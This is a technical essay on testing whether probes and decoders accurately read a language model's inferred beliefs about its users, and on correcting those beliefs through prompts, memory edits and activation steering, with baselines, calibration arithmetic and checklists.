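*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes that detect unsafe prompts, sets its floor with simple text classifiers. The first represents each prompt as a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, based on how often the word occurs in the prompt and adjusted so that rare words count for more. A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, then learns a weight for each word. The study repeats this with pairs of neighboring words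 and with short runs of characters, tries prompt length on its own, and uses the best result as the floor. Using the best result matters because a probe can look good merely by beating a badly built text classifier.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, the independent researcher Pranjal Garg adds a ceiling, the best score anyone could reach from the full input. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. Only in that gap can a probe show that the model has added something, either from its knowledge of the world or by working something out. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

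*U* = (*P* − *F*) / (*C* − *F*)

where *P* is the probe's score, *F* is the floor and *C* is the ceiling. A probe that scores 0.80 against a floor of 0.60 and a ceiling of 1 recovers half of the headroom. If the floor is 0.80, the same probe recovers none.

For language models, Garg usually has to set the ceiling at 1, because nobody knows how well a perfect reader of the text would do. This can only make a positive share too low. But a better text classifier might raise the floor, which would mean the reported share is too high. The reported share is therefore approximate.

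Some famous probes do well by this standard. One set uses Llama 2's activations to predict where in the world a named place is. Predictions from the spelling of the names alone score 0.61, where 1 is perfect. The probe on the largest model scores 0.91, which is 77% of the way from the spelling score to a perfect one. For places within New York City, whose names often contain a borough or a number, spelling scores 0.33 and the probe 0.36. That difference is within the spelling score's margin of error, so the probe gives no evidence that the model has a map of the city.

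TalkTuner's probes for user attributes perform like the New York probes. Garg computed floors from the 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute that Chen and colleagues released, in which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 played users with a given attribute. The dashboard displays readings from probes applied after an added sentence about the user. A second set of probes, meant for steering, is applied at the end of the user's message without that sentence.

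| Attribute | Always guessing the most common value | Words alone (95% interval) | Probe for display | Probe for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

For gender, the headroom is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08, and the display probe beats the floor by 0.02, so it recovers about a quarter of the headroom (27% with unrounded scores). But the floor is an estimate. If it is really 0.89, the probe recovers 0.05 of 0.11, or 45%, and if it is 0.94, the probe recovers nothing. The steering probe scores below the floor, so counting words worked slightly better than reading the activations with that probe.

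The floor is just as high when the classifier sees only the invented users' messages, so the giveaway words are in those messages. Some of these words reflect how GPT-3.5 imitates a woman or a pensioner more than how such people write. When Garg trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, the floor fell to 0.76 for gender, 0.88 for age and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. TalkTuner's probes learned from the same mixture and may have picked up the same patterns.

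The role-players were supposed to reveal the attribute, so a probe could score 0.98 whether Llama had a detailed user model or none. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out. Other evidence suggests that Llama has one. Steering changed the model's answers about flights to Hawaii, and the follow-up by Chen and colleagues reports that the user model had a causal role in every chatbot they tested.

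A test would be more informative on conversations whose wording leaves a probe more room to score above the floor, such as the ones that Llama wrote. Their floor for gender is only 0.77, which leaves nearly three times as much room as the mixture does. Another option is to train and test on different kinds of clue. Garg describes probes that learned to tell whether a statement is true from comparisons of numbers and were then tested on Spanish–English translations. The wording of the comparisons doesn't help with the translations, so the floor was 0.49, about chance, but the probes scored 0.97. Similarly, a developer could train an age probe on users who mention their work and test it on users who mention their health.

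The floor may also explain a puzzling result in *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, a small experiment on Llama 3.2. Probes identified the age group of role-played users with up to 95% accuracy, but when asked to name the group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". The experimenter concludes that the model knows the user's age but struggles to report it. Another possibility is that the probes mostly detected words such as "dinosaurs" and "retirement". Steering toward the right age did improve the model's answers, so the direction has some connection to the model's behavior.

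### A floor for decoders

Word counts are too weak a baseline for a decoder, because a decoder is a language model and can draw its own conclusions from any text it recovers. The fair comparison is a language model that gets the conversation and the question but no activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, testing the training method on which Transluce based its decoder. They used six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1, the decoder answered 64% of questions correctly on average, and so did the same model with only the text. With Ministral, another small open model, the decoder scored 61% and the text-only version 68%.

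The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. On most of the tasks, answering from these reconstructions worked about as well as using the decoder, so a decoder could succeed by recovering the text and reasoning about it. When the decoder had learned facts that the model under study had not, it often included them in its answers.

This would be a serious fault in a user panel, because a decoder could recover a mention of kimchi stew, conclude that the user is Korean, and attribute that conclusion to a model that had made no such assumption. Choi and colleagues' results hold up fairly well against this worry. They compared the decoder with asking the model directly, which is a suitable baseline for what can be inferred from the text alone, and the decoder narrowly beat it on the gender of real users. The decoder's readings also changed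 when the team strengthened neurons for a country without changing the user's words, which should not happen if the decoder only reconstructs the text.

A classifier that accurately predicted the model's beliefs about a user from the wording of the conversation alone would be good enough for a panel that people only look at. It would fail when someone used the panel to correct a belief. If steering changed the model's belief, the classifier would still give the same reading, because the words of the conversation would not have changed.

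### From test prompts to real conversations

A probe that beats the baseline on its own test set may still fail on real users. The clearest evidence is Holmov and colleagues' comparison of probes trained on stated cues with probes trained on the model's beliefs. The scores below are out of 1, and chance is 0.34.

| Model | Trained on stated cues: tested on cues → on conversations | Trained on the model's beliefs: tested on cues → on conversations |
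|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 → 0.43 | 0.72 → 0.70 |
| Qwen3 | 0.98 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| OLMo 3 | 0.98 → 0.40 | 0.65 → 0.70 |

The design of the prompts with stated cues helps explain the near-perfect scores. Holmov and colleagues used only 100 tasks and four phrasings of the cue for each value, such as "I don't have much money" for low income. They held back 30% of the tasks for the test but none of the phrasings, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognizing cue sentences it had already seen in training. A classifier using only the prompt text would probably have scored close to 1 as well.

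On the conversations, the probes trained on cues still scored about 0.66 on a measure of how well they rank conversations, where chance is 0.5. The probes trained on beliefs scored about 0.92. A designer who saw only the 0.99 would have expected a nearly flawless panel, but its readings would have been slightly better than guesses.

The second column is much better, but there are reasons not to treat 0.70 as a pass. The team compared these probes with probes fitted to random numbers, which scored 0.32, but a word-count classifier trained on the same beliefs would be a stricter test. Also, more than half of the texts, about 31,000 of 58,000, came from a collection of adversarial prompts, so even this data differs from what ordinary people type into a chatbot.

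The beliefs are also somewhat unstable. When the team reworded its questions and reordered the options, the models gave their most common answer to an average of 72 to 78% of the versions, depending on the model. For the user's intent, they did so for 92 to 95%. No probe can match a belief more consistently than the belief appears in the model's answers, so developers should measure how consistent those answers are for each attribute before blaming the probe for a low score.

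### The default user

A user's first message often reveals almost nothing about them. *What gives you away*, an informal study of Llama 3.2 with probes modeled on TalkTuner's, shows what a panel might display after such a message. After a neutral question, the probes gave a 94% probability that the user was male. "As a dad of three" raised it to 99.6%, and "as a mum of three" lowered it only to about 50%.

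The probe did respond to the word "mum", even though that last figure looks absurd. A probe's weighted sum is the logarithm of the odds, so a sum of 0 means a probability of 50%. The sum was 2.75 for the neutral question, 5.5 for the version with "dad" and 0 for the version with "mum", so both words moved it by 2.75, in opposite directions. If the neutral question had started at 0, "mum of three" would have given a 94% probability that the user was a woman.

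The starting point may come from the model or from the probe. TalkTuner's training conversations all have a user with a definite attribute, so a probe trained on them doesn't learn to recognize a lack of evidence. But the model may also assume by default that the user is a man, as ChatGPT apparently did when it recommended a suit to Viégas. "Male" on the panel is an error if it comes from the probe, but if the model does assume a man, the reading is correct and the user should probably know about it.

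Developers can distinguish a belief about the user from the model's default by measuring the revealed belief after neutral messages. Choi and colleagues measured their model's defaults by running each question with an empty system prompt, and they required a belief to exceed the default by only 0.01. That margin suits a filter for training data, but a panel needs a much larger one, or it will show tiny fluctuations as beliefs about the user. In the informal study, adding one emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female.

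A panel should be able to show "unknown" when the model's answers don't assume any value, and a label such as "male, assumed by default" when they do. Many tools can't do this because their lists of values don't include such options. Holmov and colleagues' options for education are "school" and "university", and Llama chose "university" for 94% of conversations. In some of those, it may have chosen "university" only because it had to pick something. Choi and colleagues' design is better because their judge could answer "none of the above".

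"Unknown" should also cover cases in which the model splits its probability between values. Normalized entropy is one measure of this. It is 0 if all the probability is on one value and 1 if every value is equally likely. For an income belief of 70% middle, 20% low and 10% high, it is 0.73. Holmov and colleagues found averages between 0.44 and 0.76 for their three models, so a typical belief in the least certain model was about as uncertain as this one. If the panel showed only "middle income", the user would think the model was much more certain than it is.

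Accurate panels may therefore look empty at first. The team's compressed representations of different users were also very similar, with only about a fifth of each one specific to the person. Filling the gaps with the most likely value would give users a list of stereotypes to correct, many of which the model had never applied to them.

### Rare attributes

High accuracy can also mislead if the model believes that few users have the attribute. Suppose a product has 2,000 users and the model believes that 100 of them, or 5%, have harmful intent. A probe reads the model's belief correctly for 95% of the people in both groups. It flags 95 of those 100 users, but also 5% of the other 1,900, which is another 95 people. Half of the users who see "harmful intent" on their screen are therefore shown a belief that the model doesn't hold about them.

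In general, if *b* is the share of users about whom the model holds the belief, *s* is the share of those whom the probe flags and *f* is the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake, the share of flags that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

With the same probe, 95% of flags are right if the model holds the belief about half of its users, but only 16% are right if it holds the belief about 1% of them. To make 90% of flags right in the earlier example, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.6%. The same arithmetic applies when a probe predicts a person's actual religion or health condition.

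Common values produce the opposite problem. A probe that always answered "university" would match Llama's belief about education 94% of the time, but it would miss every user the model believed had only a school education. A developer should therefore report more than overall accuracy. For each value, the report should include how often the probe detects it when the model believes it, and how often the probe is right when it gives that value.

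Errors also add up across a panel. If each entry is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a panel with TalkTuner's four attributes would be entirely correct for 81% of users, and one with Holmov and colleagues' 13 for only 51%. Many people would then see an error the first time they looked, and some would try to correct a belief that the model doesn't hold.

### Calibration and errors by group

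If a probe is well calibrated and the panel shows 80% beside many entries, about 80% of those entries should match the model's belief. We can test this by grouping readings with similar probabilities and counting the matches. If only 120 of 200 readings near 80% match, the panel should show something closer to 60% for them.

Probes can easily fail this test because of how researchers train them. Holmov and colleagues fitted theirs so that rare values carried as much total weight as common ones. This stops a probe from ignoring rare values, but it also makes the probe give probabilities as if all values were equally common. Suppose such a probe gives a 95% probability of harmful intent, or odds of 19 to 1. If the model suspects only 5% of its users, the odds before any reading are 19 to 1 against. The two cancel, so the correct probability is 50%. A developer can make this adjustment with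 a sample of real conversations, but must repeat it if the mix of users changes.

The percentage shown with a belief could be the probe's confidence in its reading or the model's confidence about the user, and most people would assume the second. If a model's answers assume Japan about half the time, its belief is weak. A panel that reads "Japan, 95%" then shows the right country but greatly overstates how much the model relies on it. Calibrating the percentage against revealed belief, which is itself a probability, gives it the meaning most people expect.

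A probe's average accuracy can hide a group for which its readings are poor. Suppose a probe is right for 97% of 1,800 users who write in their first language and 77% of 200 who write in a second language. It is right for 95% of users overall, but its error rate is nearly eight times as high for the second group. The gender probe with the 94% starting point could have this problem. If that default comes from the probe and not the model, most of the probe's errors will concern users whom the model takes for women.

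Developers should compare error rates across languages, dialects and levels of education, and between short and long conversations. They should look especially closely at education, because less educated patients found fewer of the mistakes in their notes.

These comparisons need more data than a single accuracy figure does. With 200 conversations from a group, an observed accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 3 points. With 30 conversations, the margin is about 8 points. If the model holds a belief about one in 20 users, a developer has to collect about 4,000 conversations to find 200 in which it holds that belief.

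### Information the model carries but does not use

A reading can pass all of these tests and still describe something that has no effect on the model's answers. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out this limit of probing.

A toy model shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose it has two activations. The first is 1 if the user seems wealthy, and the second is 1 if the user has mentioned something expensive. The two are equal in every conversation collected, but the model's hotel recommendation depends only on the second. A probe that reads the first is right every time and predicts perfectly which users will get the expensive hotels. Yet setting the first activation to 0 changes nothing, while setting the second to 0 makes the model recommend cheaper hotels. Observation alone can't reveal this, because the two activations never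 differ until someone changes one of them.

Real models show the same gap. Probes could read Llama's ordinary activations well, but when Holmov and colleagues steered those activations, the model's stated belief changed in only 21% of cases, compared with 13% for random pushes of the same size. Choi and colleagues found that editing the activations could move one decoder's reading to a new value while changing the model's answers much less. A panel built on that decoder would have shown users that their correction had worked, even though it had little effect on the model's answers.

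This is why Choi and colleagues require consistency and control. Consistency means the reading matches the belief revealed in the model's answers. Control means that when someone changes the reading by altering the activations, the answers change to match. They note that passing both tests does not prove a tool has found the model's one true representation of the user, and that there may be no such representation. A panel doesn't need to show one, as long as its entries predict what the model will do.

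A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the change may have been too small or in the wrong direction, or the model may store the same information elsewhere. Still, until some intervention works, a developer has no good grounds for telling users that an entry affects the answers they get.

### An acceptance checklist

The tests that take the least work should come first, since there is little point in steering with a probe that only picks up word counts. The thresholds are judgment calls, and an entry such as harmful intent needs stricter ones than a guess about taste in films. A reading that passes everything except the last test can still be useful to an engineer, but it shouldn't appear on a panel where people will take it as the reason for an answer.

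1. Compare the reading with the best text-only classifier, or for a decoder, with a language model that sees only the text. It fails if its score is within the floor's margin of error. If the floor is already close to 1, the test is uninformative and needs harder conversations.
2. Test it on real conversations, with the model's beliefs as labels and with phrasings that were absent from training. A large drop from the original test set is a failure.
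3. Try it on messages that reveal nothing. It fails if it names a value that the model's answers don't assume.
4. For each value, count how many flags are right at the rate expected among real users. It fails if a large share of the people who would see a sensitive label would see it by mistake.
5. Group the readings by probability and compare each group with the model's revealed beliefs. If entries marked 80% match much less often than that, recalibrate the probe or remove the percentages.
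6. Repeat the last two tests for each group of users. A good average does not excuse a group with several times as many errors.
7. Change the activations behind the entry and ask the model ordinary questions. The reading fails if it changes and the answers don't.

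## Correcting the picture and checking that the correction took

There are four ways to correct a wrong entry in a user model. A user can state the truth in the conversation, edit the product's stored memory, or instruct the model to disregard the attribute. These three methods change only the text the model reads, so they take almost no effort and also work with closed models. The product can also change the model's activations, but only the model's owner or someone running an open model can build this feature. The extra work makes sense only when changing the text fails, which it sometimes does.

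### Telling the model

Models seem to pick up new information about a user quickly. An informal experiment on a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 used invented conversations in which one person wrote the first two messages and someone from a different age group wrote the next three. When the newcomer announced the change, such as a mother saying she had taken over the computer because her son had gone to bed, a probe for age switched to the new group almost immediately. When the change was unannounced, such as a child's questions about a pirate teddy bear followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines, the probe took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the newcomer's age group.

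This evidence is thin. The experimenter had only four conversations for each of the 12 possible changes of age group, and the probe may have reacted to the new vocabulary rather than to a change in the model's internal picture of the user. The experimenter also stopped counting as soon as the probe predicted the new group, so the result doesn't show whether the change lasted.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, tested whether a model's picture of a user still matches the user's stated identity after a longer conversation. They used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and built 14,000 conversations from templates. In the most relevant ones, the user first states an age group, gender, race or income level, then makes six rounds of requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with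 a different group. For example, a man might say he is really into clothing design and ask for recommendations.

When the topics were neutral, the models mostly kept the stated identity, although OLMo's probe recovered the user's age group in only 67% of conversations by the end. Stereotyped topics displaced the stated identity more often. With Gemma, when users had said they were white but discussed stereotypically Asian interests, the final probe reading was "Asian" in 68% of conversations. With Llama, when women discussed stereotypically male interests, it was "male" in 39%.

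Neplenbroek and colleagues trained these probes on short introductions that stated the user's identity, so the probes may be less accurate on whole conversations, as were the cue-trained probes that Holmov and colleagues tested. The models' answers are better evidence. When the user asked "What is my gender?", none of the three models named the gender that the stereotypes suggested. But the models sometimes used that gender when the user asked for a story about their favorite hobby or a social media bio with their pronouns. On five such questions, Gemma mentioned only the stereotyped gender in 8 to 26% of answers, compared with 0 to 14% after neutral topics. A user who checked the correction by asking directly would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

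Real users are unlikely to raise six stereotyped topics in a row, so the problem is probably milder in practice. Still, three participants in the TalkTuner study noticed that the chatbot's picture of them kept changing and no longer reflected what they had said at the start.

Users could repeat the correction in every message, or the product could do it for them. Chen and colleagues object that this slows the model down, uses up its context and puts personal details into chat logs that a company may keep for training. The privacy objection seems weaker when users want the product to remember the correction, since the product then has to store it anyway.

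### Editing stored memory

Correcting stored memory is much like telling the model the correction directly, except that the product gives it to the model again in later conversations. An edit will probably matter, since Zhong and colleagues changed Claude's confidence in its own behavior by adding one fact about an unknown user's work to a memory file.

Replacing a wrong note about the user is probably better than deleting it. If the user deletes "lives in France", the model can infer it again the next time the Eiffel Tower comes up, and the software that writes the notes may put it back. A replacement such as "lives in Ohio, often visits France" gives the model evidence against that inference.

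Editing the notes also leaves the earlier messages of the current conversation in the context, including the evidence for the wrong guess. Even a correct note could lose its influence over a long conversation, as the introductions in *Reading Between the Prompts* did. A developer would have to test separately whether a note in the system prompt keeps its influence better than a statement in the user's first message.

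### Telling the model to ignore an attribute

Some users will want a guess about them to stop affecting the answers they get, even if the guess is right. The simplest way is to tell the model to ignore the user's race, gender or age. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, compares this instruction with changing the model's activations.

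The researchers generated matched conversations that differed only in their cues. One version might mention a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or playground games, while the other had neutral material in the same places. No user stated a race, gender or age. Every conversation ended with a request for five films. The researchers measured how much the films' plot summaries differed between versions, and what share of the films GPT-4o associated with a particular group. A human who labeled 90 of the films agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of them.

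They tested the instruction on Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen3, in conversations that contained two kinds of cue at once. The results depended heavily on the model. Telling Llama to ignore gender or age lowered the share of films associated with that attribute by 5 to 8 percentage points. Telling Qwen3 to ignore race lowered the share of race-associated films by 4 to 5 points, but telling it to ignore age raised the share of age-associated films by 2 to 4. Telling Mistral to ignore gender raised the share of gender-associated films by 2 to 5 points.

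An instruction is still worth trying because it takes so little effort. But developers shouldn't offer a switch labeled "ignore my gender" that only adds a sentence to the prompt unless they have checked that the sentence works on their model.

### Adding a direction and projecting one out

Changing activations requires a direction that represents the attribute. Suppose a model has only two activations, 4 and 2, and the direction for "older user" is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. As with a probe, a weighted sum measures how far the activations point toward "older", which here is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.

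To make the model treat the user as older, we multiply the direction by a chosen strength and add the result to the activations. A strength of 5 adds 3 and 4, so the activations become 7 and 6. The reading rises from 4 to 7 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 9.

To stop age from having an effect, we project the direction out, which means subtracting all of it from the activations. The reading is 4, so we subtract 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 from the first activation and 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 from the second. That leaves 1.6 and −1.2, and the reading is now 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0. The part of the activations at right angles to the direction stays the same.

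In general, with *x* for the activations and *v* for a direction of length 1, projecting out gives

*x* − *α*(*v*·*x*)*v*

where *v*·*x* is the reading and *α* is 1. Researchers sometimes raise *α* above 1 to get a larger effect. With *α* = 5 in the example, the activations become −8 and −14 and the reading becomes −16. At that strength, the method no longer removes the attribute but pushes the model hard toward the opposite value.

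Adding suits users who want to replace one value with another, and projecting out suits those who want the attribute to stop mattering. The right strength for adding depends on the model, and developers have to find it by trial. Projecting out sets the reading to 0, which may not be neutral. If conversations that reveal nothing about age have an average reading of 1, for example, then a reading of 0 corresponds to a slightly younger user.

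### Why the best reading direction was not the best control direction

TalkTuner corrects an entry by adding a direction to the model's activations. Chen and colleagues took this direction from the weights of a second set of probes, called control probes, which gave better results than the probes that read the attributes. They trained the reading probes on activations after the added sentence about the user, and the control probes on activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the model answers.

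To compare the two sets, they wrote, for each attribute, 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they generated two answers while steering toward opposite values, such as adolescent and older adult, then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its value. They added the direction in ten of the model's layers throughout each answer, using the same distance for both sets.

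| Attribute | Successes with reading probes, out of 30 | Successes with control probes, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 27 | 30 |
| Gender | 24 | 28 |
| Education | 26 | 30 |
| Socioeconomic status | 28 | 29 |

The control probes steered better on all four attributes, even though they were slightly worse at reading them. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the control probes were trained on many different requests, while the reading probes were trained on the single task of naming an attribute. A model may represent a user's age differently when it is about to state it than when it is about to recommend a hobby. If so, a product needs two directions for each entry, one for displaying it and one for editing it.

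The test was fairly easy. Guessing would have matched about 15 of the 30 pairs, and steering toward opposite extremes makes the answers easier to tell apart than a correction from middle to high income would. The test also didn't include steering in a random direction for comparison. GPT-4 judged only whether an answer fitted the attribute, although a good correction should change the recommendation without changing the facts. The false statement that there are no direct flights to Hawaii would have counted as a success, because it fits a user with little money.

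### Steering toward what the user said

Neplenbroek and colleagues used the same procedure to restore the identities users had stated. They steered the models only after the six rounds of conversation, while the models answered the test questions. The table shows how often the models' answers to the five indirect questions about gender mentioned only the gender the user had stated.

| Model | User and topics | After neutral topics | After stereotyped topics | After stereotyped topics, with steering |
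|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Woman, male topics | 52% | 41% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 | Man, female topics | 57% | 46% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 | Non-binary, female topics | 57% | 31% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 | Woman, male topics | 59% | 54% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 | Man, female topics | 66% | 63% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 | Non-binary, female topics | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| OLMo 2 | Woman, male topics | 34% | 26% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 | Man, female topics | 34% | 32% | 83% |
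| OLMo 2 | Non-binary, female topics | 63% | 60% | 76% |

Steering usually worked, but it made things worse for non-binary users of Llama. Neplenbroek and colleagues also measured which group the model rated as the most likely ending to a sentence about the user. They report that steering put the stated group first in more than 77% of conversations, but their detailed results include lower figures, such as 53 to 55% for non-binary users of Llama.

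Steering also overshot, with OLMo mentioning only the woman's stated gender in 92% of its answers, compared with 34% when the earlier topics were neutral rather than stereotyped. This may be harmless here, because gender was relevant to the questions, but a user who corrects an entry probably doesn't want the model to keep bringing it up.

Applying a correction too strongly can ruin the text. At the strength the team chose for Gemma, a story for a male user was about a man called Michael kneeling in his garden. At two and a half times that strength, the man was sitting in his "working son", and at a still higher strength the story broke down into a loop about a son who needs a real job. The right strength was 1 for Llama but 200 for Gemma, mainly because Gemma's probe weights were about 100 times smaller.

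Setting an entry to "unknown" was much harder than setting it to a value. When users had stated nothing, the team tried steering the models toward a "no information" class to cancel the effect of stereotyped topics. This made Gemma's answers somewhat less likely to mention the stereotyped gender, but it often backfired with Llama. After conversations about stereotypically Hispanic interests, the share of Llama's answers that mentioned only that group rose from 34% to 42%. A "clear" button beside an entry may therefore need a different method from the one that changes its value.

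### Learning to read and write together

Holmov and colleagues trained one system to both read and steer, instead of training a probe to read and hoping that its weights would also work for steering. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student, and leaves both unchanged.

1. The teacher processes a conversation. At one layer, a grid of numbers called the read map, *A*, compresses the 4,096 activations at the last token into 128 numbers, the user vector: *u* = *Ah*, where *h* is the activations.
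2. The student gets a multiple-choice question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second grid, the write map *B*, turns the user vector back into 4,096 numbers and adds them to the student's activations, which become *h* + *Bu*.
3. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the student's answers match those that the model gives when it has the whole conversation in front of it.

Anything the student gets right about a particular user must have come through those 128 numbers, so the user vector has to contain what the model needs to answer questions about that user. The method also constrains *B* so that it never stretches or shrinks the vector it writes.

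The training loss measures how far the student's answers are from the model's own belief. For one attribute, it is

Σ *b* ln(*b* / *b̂*)

where *b* is the probability that the model gives a value when it has seen the conversation, *b̂* is the student's probability for the same value, and the sum runs over all the values. Suppose the model rates a user's income as 70% middle, 20% low and 10% high. A student that gives each value a third has a loss of 0.30. If the student moves to 60%, 30% and 10%, the loss falls to 0.03, and it reaches 0 when the two match exactly. Training minimizes the average over about 50,000 conversations and 13 attributes.

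To change the model's belief about a user's gender from male to female, the team averages the user vectors from conversations in which the model believes the user is male, does the same for female, and takes the difference. It scales this difference to a length of 1, multiplies it by a chosen strength and writes it into the model through *B*. Ordinary steering computes the same kind of difference from the raw activations. The team tested both methods, and random directions, on 86 changes of value with 50 conversations each. The flip rate is the share of answers that changed to the intended value.

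| Model | Belief Self-Distillation | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 | 44% | 21% | 15% |

Any large enough push flips some answers, and pushes in random directions flipped more than a quarter of answers on Qwen3. Ordinary steering did only 6 to 11 points better than random directions, while the new method did 24 to 65 points better. The trained write map, *B*, accounts for part of the gain. With everything else kept the same, it did better than a random map on 85 of the 86 changes with Llama and 71 with OLMo, but only 62 with Qwen3.

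Some entries were much easier to change than others. Flip rates for how much the user trusts AI and how much they tolerate its errors ranged from 86% to 100% across all three models. Flip rates for the user's continent were 75% on Llama, 32% on OLMo and 18% on Qwen3. The team suggests that a single direction between two averages can't represent six continents well.

The 78% probably overstates what users would notice. The researchers trained the two maps to change exactly these multiple-choice answers, which gives the method an advantage over ordinary steering. They also reported each method at the strength that worked best while leaving no more than 15% of its answers unusable. And the flip rate measures stated beliefs, which can change while the model's advice stays the same. Apart from a larger experiment on inferred intent and refusals, the evidence for ordinary answers is a few examples,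 such as a story with a different protagonist and a changed film recommendation. A developer should repeat the comparison with revealed beliefs before using this method for an edit button.

The most serious problem is that correcting one attribute often changes others. When the team steered one attribute in Llama, the other 12 flipped in 37% of cases on average, so each correction also changed about four entries that nobody meant to change. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a higher estimate of someone's income might well change the estimate of their education. But a user who corrects their income and sees the entry for their politics change too would have good reason to distrust the panel.

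Some attributes may be impossible to separate in this way. The directions for trust in AI, tolerance of errors, a conversational manner and good intentions were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones 0). A user who corrects the panel to show more trust in AI would probably also make the model treat their requests as better intentioned.

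### Removing the trace of a cue

The film study removed cues by projecting them out. For each pair of conversations, the researchers subtracted the activations of the neutral version from those of the version with cues. They then checked whether the size of this difference predicted how far the recommendations shifted. The correlation was highest for Asian cues on Llama, at 0.87. For Black cues, it was at least 0.49 on all five models in this part of the study, but it was close to zero for some other cues, mostly where the recommended films had hardly changed.

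A strong correlation doesn't prove that the model represents the user's race. Someone who talks about Korean food may get Korean film recommendations because Korea has come up. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of the topic from that of a more abstract picture of the person. The distinction may not matter much to a user if removing the signal restores the recommendations they would otherwise have seen.

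To remove a cue, the team averaged the differences over many conversations and projected the resulting direction out in a few layers while the model wrote its list. In 16 of the 18 settings (three models, three pairs of cues and two possible targets per pair), removal worked at least as well as instructing the model to ignore the attribute, judged by the plot summaries. On Qwen3, removal had 2.5 to 9.2 times the effect of the instruction.

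Removal did less well when measured by the number of films associated with a group. It significantly lowered that number in only seven of the 18 settings. On Llama, the plain instruction did better than removal for every gender and age target.

The removals also varied in how much they affected other attributes. On Mistral, removing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged. On Qwen3, removing the race direction lowered the share of race-associated films by 13 points, but also lowered the share of age-associated films by 10. Only three of the seven significant reductions left the other attribute largely unaffected.

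These figures come from the strength that worked best in each setting, often *α* = 5, which pushes the activations far past zero, as in the two-number example. With exact removal, the drop shrinks from 17 points to about 1 on Mistral and from 13 to 6 on Qwen3. At *α* = 5, only 39 to 59% of the films on a list were ones the model would have recommended anyway, compared with 76 to 89% for exact removal. Much of the effect seems to come from pushing the model away from a group rather than making it neutral. The team also didn't check whether a probe could still read the attribute afterward, so the model may have kept the information.

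Another finding helps explain why correcting a single entry can have little effect. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the recommendations shifted 28 to 38% less than the sum of the cues' separate effects. If each cue alone shifts the films by 10 units, both together shift them by about 12 to 14, so completely removing one still leaves a shift of 10. A user who corrects the model's guess about their gender may see little change because the guess about their age still shifts the recommendations.

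### A protocol for judging a correction

The experiments that changed activations all used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Zhong and colleagues tested frontier models, but changed the text the models read instead of their activations. Even among the small models, the same method had a flip rate of 78% on one and 44% on another. A company should therefore test corrections on the exact model it deploys, and again whenever it updates that model.

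The test needs two sets of conversations: one in which the model holds the belief the user wants to change, and one in which it already holds the intended belief. The second set shows what a successful correction should look like, so the developer can tell when a correction goes too far.

1. Measure the revealed belief before and after the correction, using ordinary questions that played no part in building it. Suppose 15% of the model's answers assume a middle income before the correction, and 60% do so in conversations where the model already believes this. A result near 60% afterward is a success. A result of 20% means that the correction failed, and 95% means that it overshot.
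2. Repeat the test with several random directions of the same size, and give the correction credit only for what it achieves beyond them. For a correction made in text, the equivalent is an irrelevant sentence of similar length.
3. Read every other attribute before and after, and count the ones that changed. Compare this with the changes from the random directions. Also ask factual questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user, such as whether an airline flies direct.
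4. Continue the conversation, and include topics that pull toward the old belief. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured after one, three and six rounds, which is a sensible minimum. If the product promises to remember the correction, test it in a new conversation as well.
5. Check general ability while the correction is active. The film researchers gave their models 500 questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, and found a drop of at most 2.8 points even at *α* = 5. With 500 questions, the margin of error on a single score is about 4 points, so a developer who cares about small losses needs more. Text corrections need this check too. On Qwen3, the instruction to ignore demographics raised the score from 63% to 73%, which the researchers attribute to the changed prompt format.
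6. Run the same tests on a plain statement from the user, such as "I'm a woman", and on the same statement repeated in every message. If either does as well as changing the activations, the product should use it, because it is simpler and users can see exactly what it does.

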